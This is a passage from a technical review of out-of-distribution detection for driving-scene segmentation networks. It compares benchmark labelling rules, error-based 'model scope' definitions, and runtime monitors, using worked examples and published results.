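
### What one frame leaves out

Schmidt and colleagues put image H in a separate group, observability corner cases, because it fits neither of the other two types and does not contain all the information a driver needs. The system would have to get the rest from earlier frames or from general knowledge, such as the advice to drive slowly near parked cars because children may appear. Schmidt and colleagues leave the use of earlier frames to future work.

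A warning would be most useful just before H, while the parked car still hides the child. A frame from that moment shows an ordinary street and would count as in-distribution by almost any definition. Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues illustrate the problem with three frames from a junction, in which a pedestrian is visible, then hidden, then visible again. A description of the middle frame alone would not include the pedestrian. They propose keeping the pedestrian in the description, marked as not visible, which requires having seen the earlier frame.

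Even when the child is visible, a single image does not show whether the child is walking into the road or has stopped to wait, or how fast the camera car is moving. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 28 metres from 50 km/h. If the child is 20 metres ahead, the same image can therefore come before a safe stop at the lower speed or a collision at the higher one.

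Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues (2022), in *Space, Time, and Interaction*, sort the paths that road users take over time into 31 categories. They define a corner case as a highly relevant path that is usually also rare and anomalous. A pedestrian who stops in the middle of the road to tie a shoelace follows an unusual path, but it matters for safety only if a car is near. A car that runs a red light may follow an ordinary path, so recognising the problem requires knowing the colour of the light and the traffic rules.

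Research on camera images has mostly not addressed the scenario level. None of the 25 camera methods in the 2022 survey covers it. Bogdoll's dissertation reports that methods for scenarios work mainly with abstracted data instead of raw images. Breitenstein and colleagues suggest giving priority to people who appear at the edge of the visible area, so that a detector could react when only a few pixels of a person have emerged from behind an obstacle.

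Applying Schmidt and colleagues' definition to short video clips would capture movement, but it would still not distinguish rarity from danger. If a team added enough clips of children stepping out from behind cars, these would no longer count as corner cases. The network might recognise such children more reliably, but a car travelling at 50 km/h would still need 28 metres to stop. Breitenstein and colleagues' category of risky scenarios, which are familiar but dangerous, covers this case. Schmidt and colleagues do not tick that category under either type in their table.

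## Choosing test images that match the definition

Few teams can scatter cargo on public roads to create test images, so most test their detectors on public benchmarks. Each benchmark comes with labels that set which pixels count as OOD and which are left out of the score. If a team's own definition differs from the benchmark's, a good score doesn't show that the detector finds what the team counts as OOD.

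### What the labels count

Lost and Found was designed to test whether a car can find obstacles, familiar or not. *Lost and Found* (2016) presents the images and a method that uses two side-by-side cameras to recognise obstacles by their shape. The researchers placed 37 kinds of object on roads at 13 locations, and labelled the obstacles and the free road in 2,104 frames. In their evaluation, they left out objects less than 5 cm high, which they consider harmless. According to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), the objects include toys, animals and humans. The child in H could therefore count as an obstacle, although Cityscapes has a class for people.

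Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, adapted part of Lost and Found to Cityscapes by removing scenes in which the hazard was a child or a bicycle, and by labelling the buildings and other surroundings as well as the road. They also made artificial test sets by pasting objects into Cityscapes validation images. In one of these sets, they added fog to some backgrounds but still counted those backgrounds as in-distribution, so a detector that flags fog scores lower.

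*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) provides two test sets with different definitions. RoadAnomaly21 contains street images from the web and labels objects as anomalies if they do not clearly fit any of the 19 Cityscapes classes. RoadObstacle21 labels every object on the road as an obstacle, whatever its class. The tree in F is ordinary vegetation under the first rule and an obstacle under the second.

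*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) describes StreetHazards, a dataset made by inserting 250 different 3D models into the driving simulator CARLA. The models include whales, pirate ships and bathtubs, but also motorcycles and fire engines, even though "vehicle" is one of the 12 training classes. The reference distribution is a set of simulated towns, so every frame would be unfamiliar to the Cityscapes network.

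*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) contains 4,006 images recorded in real fog, rain, snow and darkness in Switzerland and labelled with the 19 Cityscapes classes. It has no OOD labels, and researchers who use it to test OOD detection treat each whole image as OOD.

The last column of the table applies each labelling rule to images B to G.

| Benchmark | Source of images | Labelled OOD | Ignored pixels | Images that count |
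|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | Real roads with staged obstacles | Obstacles on the road | Everything except obstacles and free road | E, F |
| Fishyscapes | Pasted objects, and relabelled Lost and Found frames | Pasted objects or staged obstacles | Other things outside the 19 classes | E |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Web photographs | Objects that fit none of the 19 classes | Ambiguous regions and minor background objects | E, and possibly some vehicles in D |
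| RoadObstacle21 | Real roads, mostly photographed by the team | Any object surrounded by road | Everything outside the road | E, F |
| StreetHazards | Computer-generated streets | Inserted 3D models | No void class; "background" is a training class | E, if rendered in the simulator |
| ACDC | Real drives in bad conditions | Nothing; users count the whole image | Objects outside the 19 classes | C, but B is probably too clear |

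None of these benchmarks would count the dead part of the sensor in G. ACDC would also ignore the crate in E because it fits none of the 19 classes.

The ignored pixels also affect the scores. Chan and colleagues calculate that obstacles make up 0.12% of the pixels in the Lost and Found test images, after removing known classes, and labelled road makes up another 15%. The rest is ignored, so a detector could flag every building without lowering its score. In RoadAnomaly21, anomalies cover 14% of the pixels and ordinary objects cover 82%. Suppose a detector finds 95% of the OOD pixels and wrongly flags 1% of the other scored pixels. On Lost and Found, 43% of the scored pixels it flags would be OOD, compared with 94% on RoadAnomaly21.

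Changing the list of known classes can matter as much. Hendrycks and colleagues also made BDD-Anomaly, a set of real street images in which bicycles, motorcycles and trains count as unknown. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) also uses a version that counts bicycles as known. Bicycles make up about 70% of the objects in the three classes, so most of the anomalous objects become known even though the images stay the same. For the Cityscapes network, all three classes are known.

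The tasks also differ in difficulty. In 2025, Schmidt and colleagues separated ACDC from Cityscapes almost perfectly but had much less success with the obstacles in Lost and Found. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) describes a newer benchmark, ComsAmy, which combines unusual objects with varied weather. This mix is closer to real driving, but if a detector misses a crate in fog, the score doesn't show whether the crate or the fog caused the error.

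### What ACDC adds for fog

Fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and ACDC's labels help with this problem. Annotators first labelled only what they could identify with certainty in the bad-weather image. They then filled in or corrected labels using the video and a clear image of the same place. Pixels whose labels changed are called invalid, meaning that the image alone does not show what is there. One of ACDC's metrics gives a higher score to a network that is confident on valid pixels and unsure on invalid ones, so the same foggy frame can test both segmentation and warning.

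The same camera recorded the clear images on the same routes, so they could also serve as the missing control for Schmidt and colleagues' detector. The camera was in front of the windscreen in clear weather and at night but behind it in fog, rain and snow, so the night images would give the cleanest comparison.

### Unlabelled but not unseen

A benchmark may count an object as unknown even though it appears in the network's training images. For example, the Cityscapes annotators marked suitcases as void, so the network never learns to label them. But a suitcase's pixels still affect the network's predictions for the road beside it, so training adjusts the parameters to label that road correctly.

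Chan and colleagues acknowledge that void regions "are not strictly anomalies since they are seen during training", and give this as one reason for adding the obstacle task. When Blum and colleagues paste objects into Cityscapes images, they leave the original void pixels out of the scoring. A detector is therefore not penalised for flagging a real suitcase in the background, but the training set still contains suitcases.

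To measure how much a network can learn from void pixels, Blum and colleagues also trained one with void as an extra class and used the score for that class to detect unknown objects. That score's average precision on the real obstacles was 10.3%, compared with 1.8% for the usual confidence score. On objects pasted from a general photo collection, it was 45.0%, compared with 12.9%. Adding the class lowered the mean IoU on Cityscapes from 80.3% to 70.4%.

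Void pixels contain useful examples of things outside the 19 classes, but the benefit depends on how the network uses them. When Blum and colleagues trained a network to be unsure about void pixels, its average precision on the real obstacles was only 1.7%. Hendrycks and colleagues used the "background" class to detect inserted objects in StreetHazards and got an AUROC of 58.6%, well below the 87.7% of the usual confidence score, probably because a simulated town's background has little in common with inserted objects such as a whale.

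These experiments don't show how much an ordinary network learns from void pixels that its training program skips. To measure that, someone would have to remove the suitcases from the training images, retrain the network and see whether detection improves. Until then, a team can at least report whether a detector used void pixels as examples, and avoid ranking it against detectors that didn't.

If a team trains on Lost and Found's training set, the leak is more obvious, because only nine of the 35 kinds of object in the test set are absent from the training set.

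### Detecting the paste instead of the object

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that pasted objects in Fishyscapes can be lit from a different direction than the street and may be at unnatural angles. A detector could use these signs to find the objects without recognising that they are unfamiliar.

Blum and colleagues' results are a test of this. They planned to update one of their pasted sets every three months with new objects from the web. Between March and June 2019 they also improved the blending, for example by adding motion blur, blur for distance and glow from overexposure. The table shows the FPR@95 for four methods, with OOD pixels as the positive class.

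| Method | Pasted, March | Pasted with better blending, June | Real obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual confidence score | 33.6% | 38.1% | 44.8% |
| Void as an extra class | 13.3% | 14.7% | 22.1% |
| Nearest neighbours among training features | 13.7% | 33.1% | 30.0% |
| Learned density of training features | 9.3% | 47.1% | 47.2% |

The last two methods compare a pixel's features with those of the training images, and both did much worse after the blending improved. Their June results are close to their results on real obstacles. The pasted objects changed too, but if the cause were that the new objects were harder to recognise, the first two methods should also have done much worse. The feature-based methods had therefore probably been detecting the pasting to a large extent.

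StreetHazards avoids mismatched light by rendering the object and the street together. But the inserted models and the simulator's own objects come from different libraries, so their modelling style may differ. Hendrycks and colleagues also say the objects' sizes and positions are not always realistic.

A simple control would be to paste ordinary cars into the street images by the same method. A detector that flags the pasted cars but not the original ones is reacting to the pasting.

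### Familiar objects in general image benchmarks

Benchmarks for ImageNet classifiers have a similar problem with familiar objects. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) call an image OOD only if it contains no object from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, even in the background. They checked 400 random images from each of the most common OOD test sets. In Places, a set of scenes, 59.5% of the clear cases contained an object from an ImageNet class. Given the sample size, the true share is probably within about five percentage points of that.

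Some of the overlap comes from similar categories, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other images the familiar object is incidental, such as a plane in a picture of the sky. Even the best possible detector would score badly on such a set. If its threshold accepts 95% of ImageNet images, it should also accept about 95% of the familiar images, which make up 59.5% of the Places set. Its false positive rate would then be 0.95 × 59.5%, or about 57%, even if it rejected every unfamiliar image.

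The overlap can also favour weaker networks. In one of Bitterwolf and colleagues' examples, a strong network recognises a pole beside a desert road, which is a known class, and the test penalises its confidence. A weaker network misses the pole, has low confidence on the image and gets credit for rejecting it. When the researchers removed images containing known classes from their Places sample, the false positive rate fell by 19.6 percentage points for the usual confidence score and 26.3 points for the Mahalanobis distance.

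They then built a cleaner test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. The researchers inspected every image themselves and removed doubtful cases. For instance, they don't count a Sumatran orangutan as OOD, because ImageNet's "orangutan" class could include it, although one of the class's alternative names refers only to the Bornean species. ImageNet-OOD, another manually curated set, has 31,807 images from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

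In *ClusterMine*, Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025) report that the older benchmarks are still widely used, and they repeat the estimate of almost 60% for Places. Their own method had an AUROC of 92.9% on NINCO, the highest in their comparison, and 99.0% on a set of plant photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues had found familiar objects in only 2.5% of the plant photographs, so that test set is fairly clean, but the plants are probably easier to detect.

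NINCO's rule doesn't work for whole street images. Image E contains a road and probably cars and buildings, so the rule would count it as in-distribution despite the crate. A driving team needs labels for pixels or objects, and should check for familiar objects within the regions labelled OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues also made simple artificial images to test for problems such as camera failure. Many detectors had trouble with these, including some that did well on natural photographs. A good score on E is therefore weak evidence that a detector will do well on G.

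### Classifying a dataset by its results

In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) used a network's accuracy, rather than labels for unusual objects, to decide whether a whole dataset was OOD. For each of three networks trained on Cityscapes, they took the outputs for correctly classified training pixels and fitted a normal distribution to those of each class. On new images, they computed the Mahalanobis distance between a pixel's output and the distribution for its predicted class, and rejected the prediction if the distance was too large.

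A stricter threshold should leave fewer errors but also fewer predictions. Henriksson and colleagues measured this trade-off using risk, which is 100% minus the IoU on the accepted pixels, and coverage, which is the share of labelled pixels that still have a prediction. They called a dataset in-distribution if some threshold kept risk at 15% or less and coverage at 50% or more. The table shows the coverage at 15% risk.

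| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab with MobileNet | DeepLab with ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360 training set, Karlsruhe | 94.6% | 62.2% | 98.3% |
| KITTI-360 validation set, Karlsruhe | 86.2% | 46.4% | 93.5% |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 0.3% | 0.01% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.07% |

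Whether a dataset is OOD depends on the network as well as the images. The KITTI-360 validation set is in-distribution for two networks and OOD for the third. It also depends on the limits. A2D2 would be in-distribution for the third network in the table if the permitted risk were 15.24% instead of 15%.

Differences in labelling and camera angle may explain more of the low coverage on A2D2 and BDD100K than unfamiliar streets do. A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes does, so the scoring may have counted reasonable predictions as errors. Some BDD100K cameras don't point straight ahead. KITTI-360, which did best, follows Cityscapes' labelling rules and was recorded in a city near the training cities. Henriksson and colleagues acknowledge these differences and suggest retraining the networks on several datasets for a fairer comparison.

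The coverage figures are also optimistic, because the researchers varied the threshold separately for each image over the range of distances in that image. They say this shows the method at its best but isn't feasible in a moving car. On several datasets, a stricter threshold increased PSPNet's risk, which means it was rejecting correct predictions and keeping wrong ones. The experiment shows how accuracy and coverage trade off on each dataset, but a dataset that fails the test isn't necessarily OOD under a team's chosen definition.

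### Rare events

Some newer driving datasets contain scenes chosen because they are rare. Waymo, which operates robotaxis, released one for systems that plan a route directly from camera images. *WOD-E2E* (2025) describes its 4,021 segments, about 12 hours of driving, which show situations that occur less than 0.03% of the time. These situations include people who are hard to see and road users who behave unusually, so image H would fit well.

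Rare events can still be in the training data. If 0.03% of street images show a certain event, a random sample of 2,975 images has a 59% chance of including it at least once, and a million images would include it about 300 times. WOD-E2E has 2,037 training segments, as *HERMES* (2026) reports, and 1,505 test segments. A model trained on the training segments has learned from many rare situations. Because the test segments were selected in the same way, they are by convention in-distribution held-out data relative to that training set.

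A common event can also be absent from the training data. Snow isn't rare in a German winter, but the Cityscapes team avoided recording in heavy snow. WOD-E2E suits a team that wants to know how well a car drives in rare situations. Its main score, based on human raters' preferences, measures the driving, not whether a detector would recognise anything unfamiliar.

### Familiar categories that models miss

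It is harder to test vision-language models with new classes, because nobody can list everything a model has learned from the web. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore use familiar categories in *OODBench*. They look for objects that are marginal to the scene or have an unusual form, and call them "semantic OOD" although their classes are not new.

The images come from Cityscapes, nuScenes and two general collections. Two models, CLIP and BLIP-2, score how well each image matches the name of an object in it. A model selects an image and name as a candidate pair if it scores the match below 0.05 or scores another name higher. Pairs that both models select are "hard", and pairs that only one selects are "simple". People then check a sample. The final benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image contains a bicycle. Each question also appears in a negative form,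 so always answering "yes" gives 50% accuracy.

All ten models tested did worse on the hard pairs than on ordinary ones. GPT-4o, now an old model, answered 92.0% of the ordinary questions correctly, 73.4% of the simple ones and 65.1% of the hard ones. LLaVA-NeXT's recall was 41% on the hard pairs, compared with 84% on ordinary pairs. Missing a cyclist at the edge of the picture is a serious error for a car, even if "cyclist" is a familiar word.

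It is less clear that these pairs are OOD. Taken literally, the rule about other names would select most objects on any busy street, because only one name can have the highest score. A traffic light in image A could qualify just because the picture matches "car" better. Lin and colleagues report that pairs selected in the same way overlapped very little with the training data of nearly all the open models they examined. For closed models, their evidence is the drop in accuracy, which would also occur if the objects were familiar but small. OODBench is a reasonable test of whether a model notices inconspicuous objects, but a poor source of labels for the Cityscapes network.

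### Accepting a test set

Before using a test set, a team should check that it meets these criteria:

- The labelling rule agrees with the team's definition on its own example images. A team that wants to detect the tree in F as well as the crate in E can use RoadObstacle21 but not RoadAnomaly21.
- Few of the regions labelled OOD contain familiar objects. Inspecting 400 random examples gives the share to within about five percentage points.
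- The team has searched the void regions of the training images for the test objects, and describes any it finds there as unlabelled instead of unseen.
- The scored pixels include the places where false alarms would matter. If the car would brake for a false alarm on the pavement, a test that scores only the road is not enough.
- A control set shares the camera and processing but lacks the change of interest. For darkness, this could be ACDC's clear images, and for pasted crates, it could be pasted cars.
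- The final results come from real images, even if the team used artificial ones during development.
- There are enough different objects and places. Chan and colleagues count 31 kinds of obstacle in the 327 images of RoadObstacle21, but only nine in 1,203 images of Lost and Found, because many of the latter are frames from the same videos.

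## Checking the definition against the model's errors

A test set that matches a team's definition measures how well a detector finds fog or crates, but not whether finding them prevents mistakes. Guérin and colleagues propose asking only whether the model is wrong about an image, instead of which distribution the image came from.

They call the set of inputs on which a model is correct its scope. If f(x) is the model's output for an input x, and Ω(x) is the correct answer, the model scope is

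D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

An input is out-of-model-scope if the model gets it wrong, and a perfect monitor would reject exactly those inputs. Two networks trained on the same images will usually have different scopes, so each needs its own monitor.

An OOD label can disagree with the network's actual errors in two ways. The network may segment image B correctly despite the light fog, in which case rejecting B makes the system less available for no benefit. The network may also miss a cyclist on an ordinary dry street like the one in image A, and an OOD detector that works as intended will accept that frame.

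Guérin and colleagues consider their definition unambiguous, and it is for a model that gives one answer per image, but a segmentation network gives about 2.1 million. Two Cityscapes annotators agreed on 96% of pixels, so a network that matched one of them would still differ from the other on roughly 84,000 pixels per frame. If any wrong pixel counts as an error, the definition puts practically every street image outside the model's scope. A team therefore has to choose a tolerance, such as "no person missed completely", and that takes as much judgement as deciding how thick fog must be to count as out-of-distribution.

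### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

To measure how much the two approaches differ in practice, Guérin and colleagues used three sets of small images as in-distribution data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They paired each with nine OOD sets. Three contained new classes, three contained the original test images with changed brightness, blur or coarser pixels, and three contained adversarial attacks, tiny alterations designed to make a network fail. They tested the 27 OOD sets with two network architectures, which gave 54 test cases.

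They then simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known labels to reject every OOD image and accept all others. In the median case with new classes, this detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors. The rest were misclassified in-distribution test images. The detector missed a larger share of errors with altered images and with attacks.

The figure of 7% depends on the mix of images. Suppose a network misclassifies 8% of 10,000 familiar images, and the test adds 10,000 images of new classes, which it cannot classify correctly. The network makes 10,800 errors, and a perfect OOD detector misses the 800 on familiar images, or 7.4%. If the test adds only 100 new-class images, the network makes 900 errors and the detector misses 89% of them. Unknown objects are rare on most roads, so the second mix is probably closer to real driving.

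Under a covariate shift, the same perfect detector also rejects correct predictions, because a changed image still has a correct label and the network often predicts it. In one example with brightened CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell by about 13 points but stayed above 80%. If the aim is to catch errors, a detector that rejects all those images is wrong more than 80% of the time.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, and the ranking depended on whether the aim was to catch errors or OOD images. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects anything outside them, caught the most errors but didn't stand out at catching OOD images. When the researchers left misclassified training images out of the boxes, its average recall of errors rose from 75% to 77%, with the same precision. So even a monitor for errors has a reference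 distribution, in this case the training images that the network gets right.

### Runways and streets

CIFAR and SVHN images are only 32 by 32 pixels. The closest repetition on larger images comes from aviation. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find the runway in computer-generated landing images. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a false box.

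The OOD monitor measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edges, and flags extreme values. The model-scope monitor puts boxes around the network's internal features for correct detections. All figures in the table are shares of all test images.

| Test images | Errors without a monitor | OOD monitor: errors caught | OOD monitor: correct images rejected | Model-scope monitor: errors caught | Model-scope monitor: correct images rejected |
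|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.2% | 4.1% | 15.0% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| Light fog | 24.2% | 8.9% | 31.1% | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| Dense fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

On unaltered images, both monitors caught about a fifth of the errors, but the OOD monitor rejected more than twice as many correct images. In dense fog, the OOD monitor caught nearly all the errors by rejecting 95% of the images. Only 30% of those rejections were errors, barely above the 29% expected from random rejection. In the same fog, 47% of the model-scope monitor's rejections were errors, but it missed most of the errors. Under strong noise, it did worse than random rejection.

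Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other and should run one after another. The noise result supports this, because a monitor that relies on the network's internal features can fail when the network does. The fog result supports it less strongly. The OOD monitor also uses only four simple measurements, so its results may not hold for better ones.

For street images, the best evidence is a comparison of networks rather than monitors. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* took networks trained on Cityscapes and tested them on images of Indian streets and on the bad-weather images in ACDC. It measured whether each network was less confident on pixels it got wrong and, separately, whether its average confidence was lower on unfamiliar images than on Cityscapes. On ACDC, newer networks segmented better than older ones and were better at giving lower confidence to the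 pixels they got wrong. But they were worse at separating unfamiliar images from Cityscapes, a task on which a small, older network did best.

A plausible explanation is that when a network handles fog well, its confidence can justifiably stay high on foggy images, which makes confidence less useful for detecting fog. A team that chose its network by OOD detection alone might therefore pick one that makes more mistakes.

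Error-based measures can also depend on choices that are easy to miss, such as the threshold for calling a pixel uncertain. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich, 2026) compares ways of estimating a network's uncertainty on Cityscapes. Averaging the outputs of ten decoders, the parts that turn features into labels, gave the best estimates, but it was much slower and slightly reduced accuracy. The paper uses each image's median uncertainty as the threshold, so about half the pixels in every image count as uncertain, whether it shows a clear day or dense fog. This can show where in a frame errors are likely, but not whether the whole frame is worse than usual.

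### New classes or wrong answers

Disagreement about the aim has also made detectors seem to improve when they had not. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) distinguishes new-class detection, where an image is OOD if its class was absent from training, from failure detection, where it is OOD if the model misclassifies it. Its test images come from the same large collection as ImageNet's, which limits differences in how people gathered the two sets.

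They tested nine detectors on 13 networks. The table shows the average AUROC for four of the detectors. The familiar images are ordinary ImageNet photographs in the first two columns of results and sketches of the same classes in the last.

| Detector | New-class detection | Failure detection | New-class detection, familiar classes as sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 79.8% | 86.9% | 46.4% |
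| Highest raw class score (Max-Logit) | 80.5% | 84.1% | 41.0% |
| Features and class scores combined (ViM) | 79.8% | 82.5% | 31.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.8% | 65.9% | 30.7% |

The highest class probability, the simplest of the nine scores, was the best at detecting failures, and no newer detector beat it by more than a point at detecting new classes. Every value in the last column is below 50%, so the detectors usually scored a sketch of a familiar class as more unusual than a photograph of a new one. If a driving team used such a detector to find crates, it might mostly flag changes in the weather instead.

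Max-Logit shows how a detector can get better at detecting new classes but worse at detecting failures. It ranked new-class images almost the same as the simplest score did. Its small advantage came from ranking misclassified ImageNet photographs as more familiar. Accepting those photographs is correct in new-class detection but a mistake in failure detection.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence, but the share of new-class images that ViM ranked as less familiar than the photograph fell from 99% to 62%. They then applied several detectors to untrained networks with random parameters. The scores should have been no better than chance, but the detectors consistently scored blurred images as OOD and noisy ones as in-distribution. Some of what looks like knowledge of the training data is therefore a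 reaction to blur and noise that occurs even without training.

The results vary even more across more kinds of shift. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors on new classes, attacks, synthetic images, corruptions such as snow, and photographs with several familiar classes. On one network, the detector ViM had an AUROC of 96% for new classes but 57% for attacks.

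The photographs with several classes are awkward for both definitions. In a picture of a knife and a hat, both classes are familiar, but a classifier that can name only one will give an incomplete answer. A system that looks for dangerous objects could label the picture safe because it recognised the hat. The Cityscapes network avoids this problem by labelling each pixel.

### Following the weather

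Most of these tests compare familiar objects in good conditions with unfamiliar objects in any condition. On the road, fog affects familiar objects such as cars as well as unfamiliar ones. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same noise, blur or weather effects to familiar and unfamiliar images. Detectors that relied on statistics of the training data fell to an AUROC of around 50%.

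Their own method, DART, lets the reference change with the conditions. It keeps two average feature vectors, one for images it currently considers familiar and one for the rest:

1. For the first batch of images, DART uses the classifier's confidence to divide them into two groups, and averages the features in each.
2. For later batches, it scores each image by its distance from the two averages. If an image is 1 unit from the familiar average and 3 from the other, its score is 1 − 1/(1 + 3) = 0.75, where higher means more familiar.
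3. It divides the new batch by these scores and moves both averages a little towards the new groups.

On ImageNet with these effects, DART's average AUROC was at least nine points higher than that of any earlier method in the comparison. DART needs no labels and doesn't retrain the network. In the main tests, however, half of every batch was OOD. Lee and colleagues also tested other proportions, but they still assumed a stream that mixes both kinds of image. A car may drive for hours without meeting an unknown object, and the second average would then represent something else, perhaps just difficult streets.

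A driving team that uses this method is choosing what OOD means. Once the reference includes enough foggy frames, fog counts as in-distribution and only the crate in the fog is OOD. This suits a team that expects its network to generalise to fog, but it would be a mistake for a team that wants a warning when visibility drops.

### Shifts that matter to the task

Another approach keeps the reference fixed but ignores changes that don't affect the model. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, treat the model's output as a function f and the reference distribution as a density p. For each input they compute

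Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x)

The gradient ∇f(x) shows which small changes to the input affect the output most, ∇log p(x) points towards more probable inputs, and Δf(x) measures the curvature of f. Over data from the reference distribution, the average is zero. If the data instead have density q, the average is

−E_q[∇f(x) · ∇log(q(x)/p(x))]

This is far from zero only if the data have moved in directions to which the model responds.

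Suppose, for example, that a model has two inputs, which follow N(0, 1) independently, and computes f = x₂ − x₁. The first formula reduces to x₁ − x₂. If both inputs rise by 5, their difference doesn't change, so the average score stays at zero. If x₁ rises by 5 and x₂ falls by 5, the average score is 10. A density threshold can't separate these cases, because the data have moved equally far from the centre in both.

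Kozyra and Reinert found the same pattern with handwritten digits. Moving a digit within the frame changed neither the accuracy nor the score, while rotating it lowered the accuracy and raised the score. Results on standard benchmarks were more modest. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, TASTE's AUROC averaged 63% across attacks, corruptions and other datasets, which was the highest of ten methods but still low. On ImageNet, an extended version of TASTE was best overall, though ViM was clearly better on the usual OOD datasets.

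The method depends on a good estimate of ∇log p. A more basic limitation is that the score measures only the model's sensitivity, which may not reflect what matters on the road, so the name "task-aware" slightly overstates what it does. If a crate hardly affects the Cityscapes network's output and the network labels it as road, the score can stay low even though the label is dangerously wrong.

### Three arguments for keeping the distribution

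The main practical objection to model scope is that nobody can observe errors on the road without labels. Dario and colleagues call the definition "purely theoretical", since applying it to a new image requires the correct answer. Guérin and colleagues reply that they propose using the definition only to evaluate monitors, and labels are available for testing. That is a good reply for test data, but a monitor in the car still needs something it can measure, and a comparison with reference data is one of the few options. It is also useful to know when other checks stop working. Keser and colleagues argue that detectors of unknown objects need a separate system to determine when they are reliable, and a whole-image monitor can serve this purpose.

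Some errors become visible soon afterwards. A car that predicts where a cyclist will be in three seconds can check the prediction three seconds later. In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) monitor these errors with a method based on CUSUM, a running total that triggers an alarm when errors stay larger than expected. They found that errors switch between low and high levels as the driving context changes, and that adapting the threshold to the current level reduced both detection delays and false alarms. Segmentation has no equally convenient check, although later frames from closer up could provide a partial one.

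Unknown objects raise a different problem because no available label is correct. Guérin and colleagues count every prediction for a new class as an error. But the Cityscapes score excludes void pixels, so a team that defined errors by this score would not count it as an error if a network labelled the crate in E as road. The team can fix this by counting any confident label on an unknown object as an error, but it then needs a list of known classes, so it is in effect using the semantic definition of OOD.

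A model's errors can still test a definition of out-of-distribution data. *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (2024) describes a network whose labelled training images came from Cityscapes and which classified a pile of timber in Scotland as a vehicle. The network's uncertainty was high, so a monitor could have rejected the label. Mistaking the timber for a vehicle would also be much safer for a car than mistaking it for road.

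The third argument is that a correct answer on an unfamiliar image may be luck. In C's dense fog, the network might label a hidden region as building because buildings usually stand there. Under model scope, this counts as fully correct. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by redefining "out-of-model-scope". Its monitor checks whether a runway network has found enough features that matter for its task, such as runway edges. If not, the monitor discards the prediction, even if it is right.

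To find these features, Valentin and colleagues broke the network's internal responses into 512 recurring patterns. They treated a pattern as relevant to the task if it behaved similarly in images from four sources, and as a matter of style if it did not. The monitor used 34 of the patterns and had an AUROC of 96% on an artificial test set. However, about 22% of the 34 were patterns of style, and a pattern that behaves similarly across four sources doesn't necessarily concern the runway.

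Luck is mainly a problem when a team has few test images. Three well-segmented frames in dense fog give the team little reason to trust the next answer, but luck is no longer a believable explanation once the network has done well on 1,000 independent frames of that kind of fog. The argument from luck therefore supports a distribution-based warning for conditions that a team has barely tested, and it weakens as labelled examples accumulate. A team could reasonably consider dropping the warning for light fog, which did little harm to segmentation in Schmidt and colleagues' tests.

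### Judging the whole vehicle

Sinha and colleagues separate distributional shift from functional uncertainty, which a single OOD label tends to combine. Distributional shift suits statements about averages, such as how much accuracy drops at night. Functional uncertainty is about when we can trust a particular model's individual predictions. It can be high without any shift, for example on a rare input that the training set barely covers. The model can also be right by luck about an image on which we had no good reason to trust it.

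They argue that even functional uncertainty is too narrow, and that engineers should judge how the whole robot behaves. For example, if a delivery drone's camera system misses a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed, a collision is unlikely, but missing a nearby tree can be disastrous. The drone might use other sensors to detect that its camera system is unreliable. It could also fly more cautiously where it has little data, which makes unfamiliar situations less frequent.

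Among the eight images, judging the whole vehicle matters most for F and H, where the network can label every pixel correctly and the car can still hit the tree or the child. But this approach gives no stable definition of OOD data, because the outcome for the same image depends on speed, brakes and what the other sensors detect. It is more useful for deciding how the car should respond when an image is flagged.

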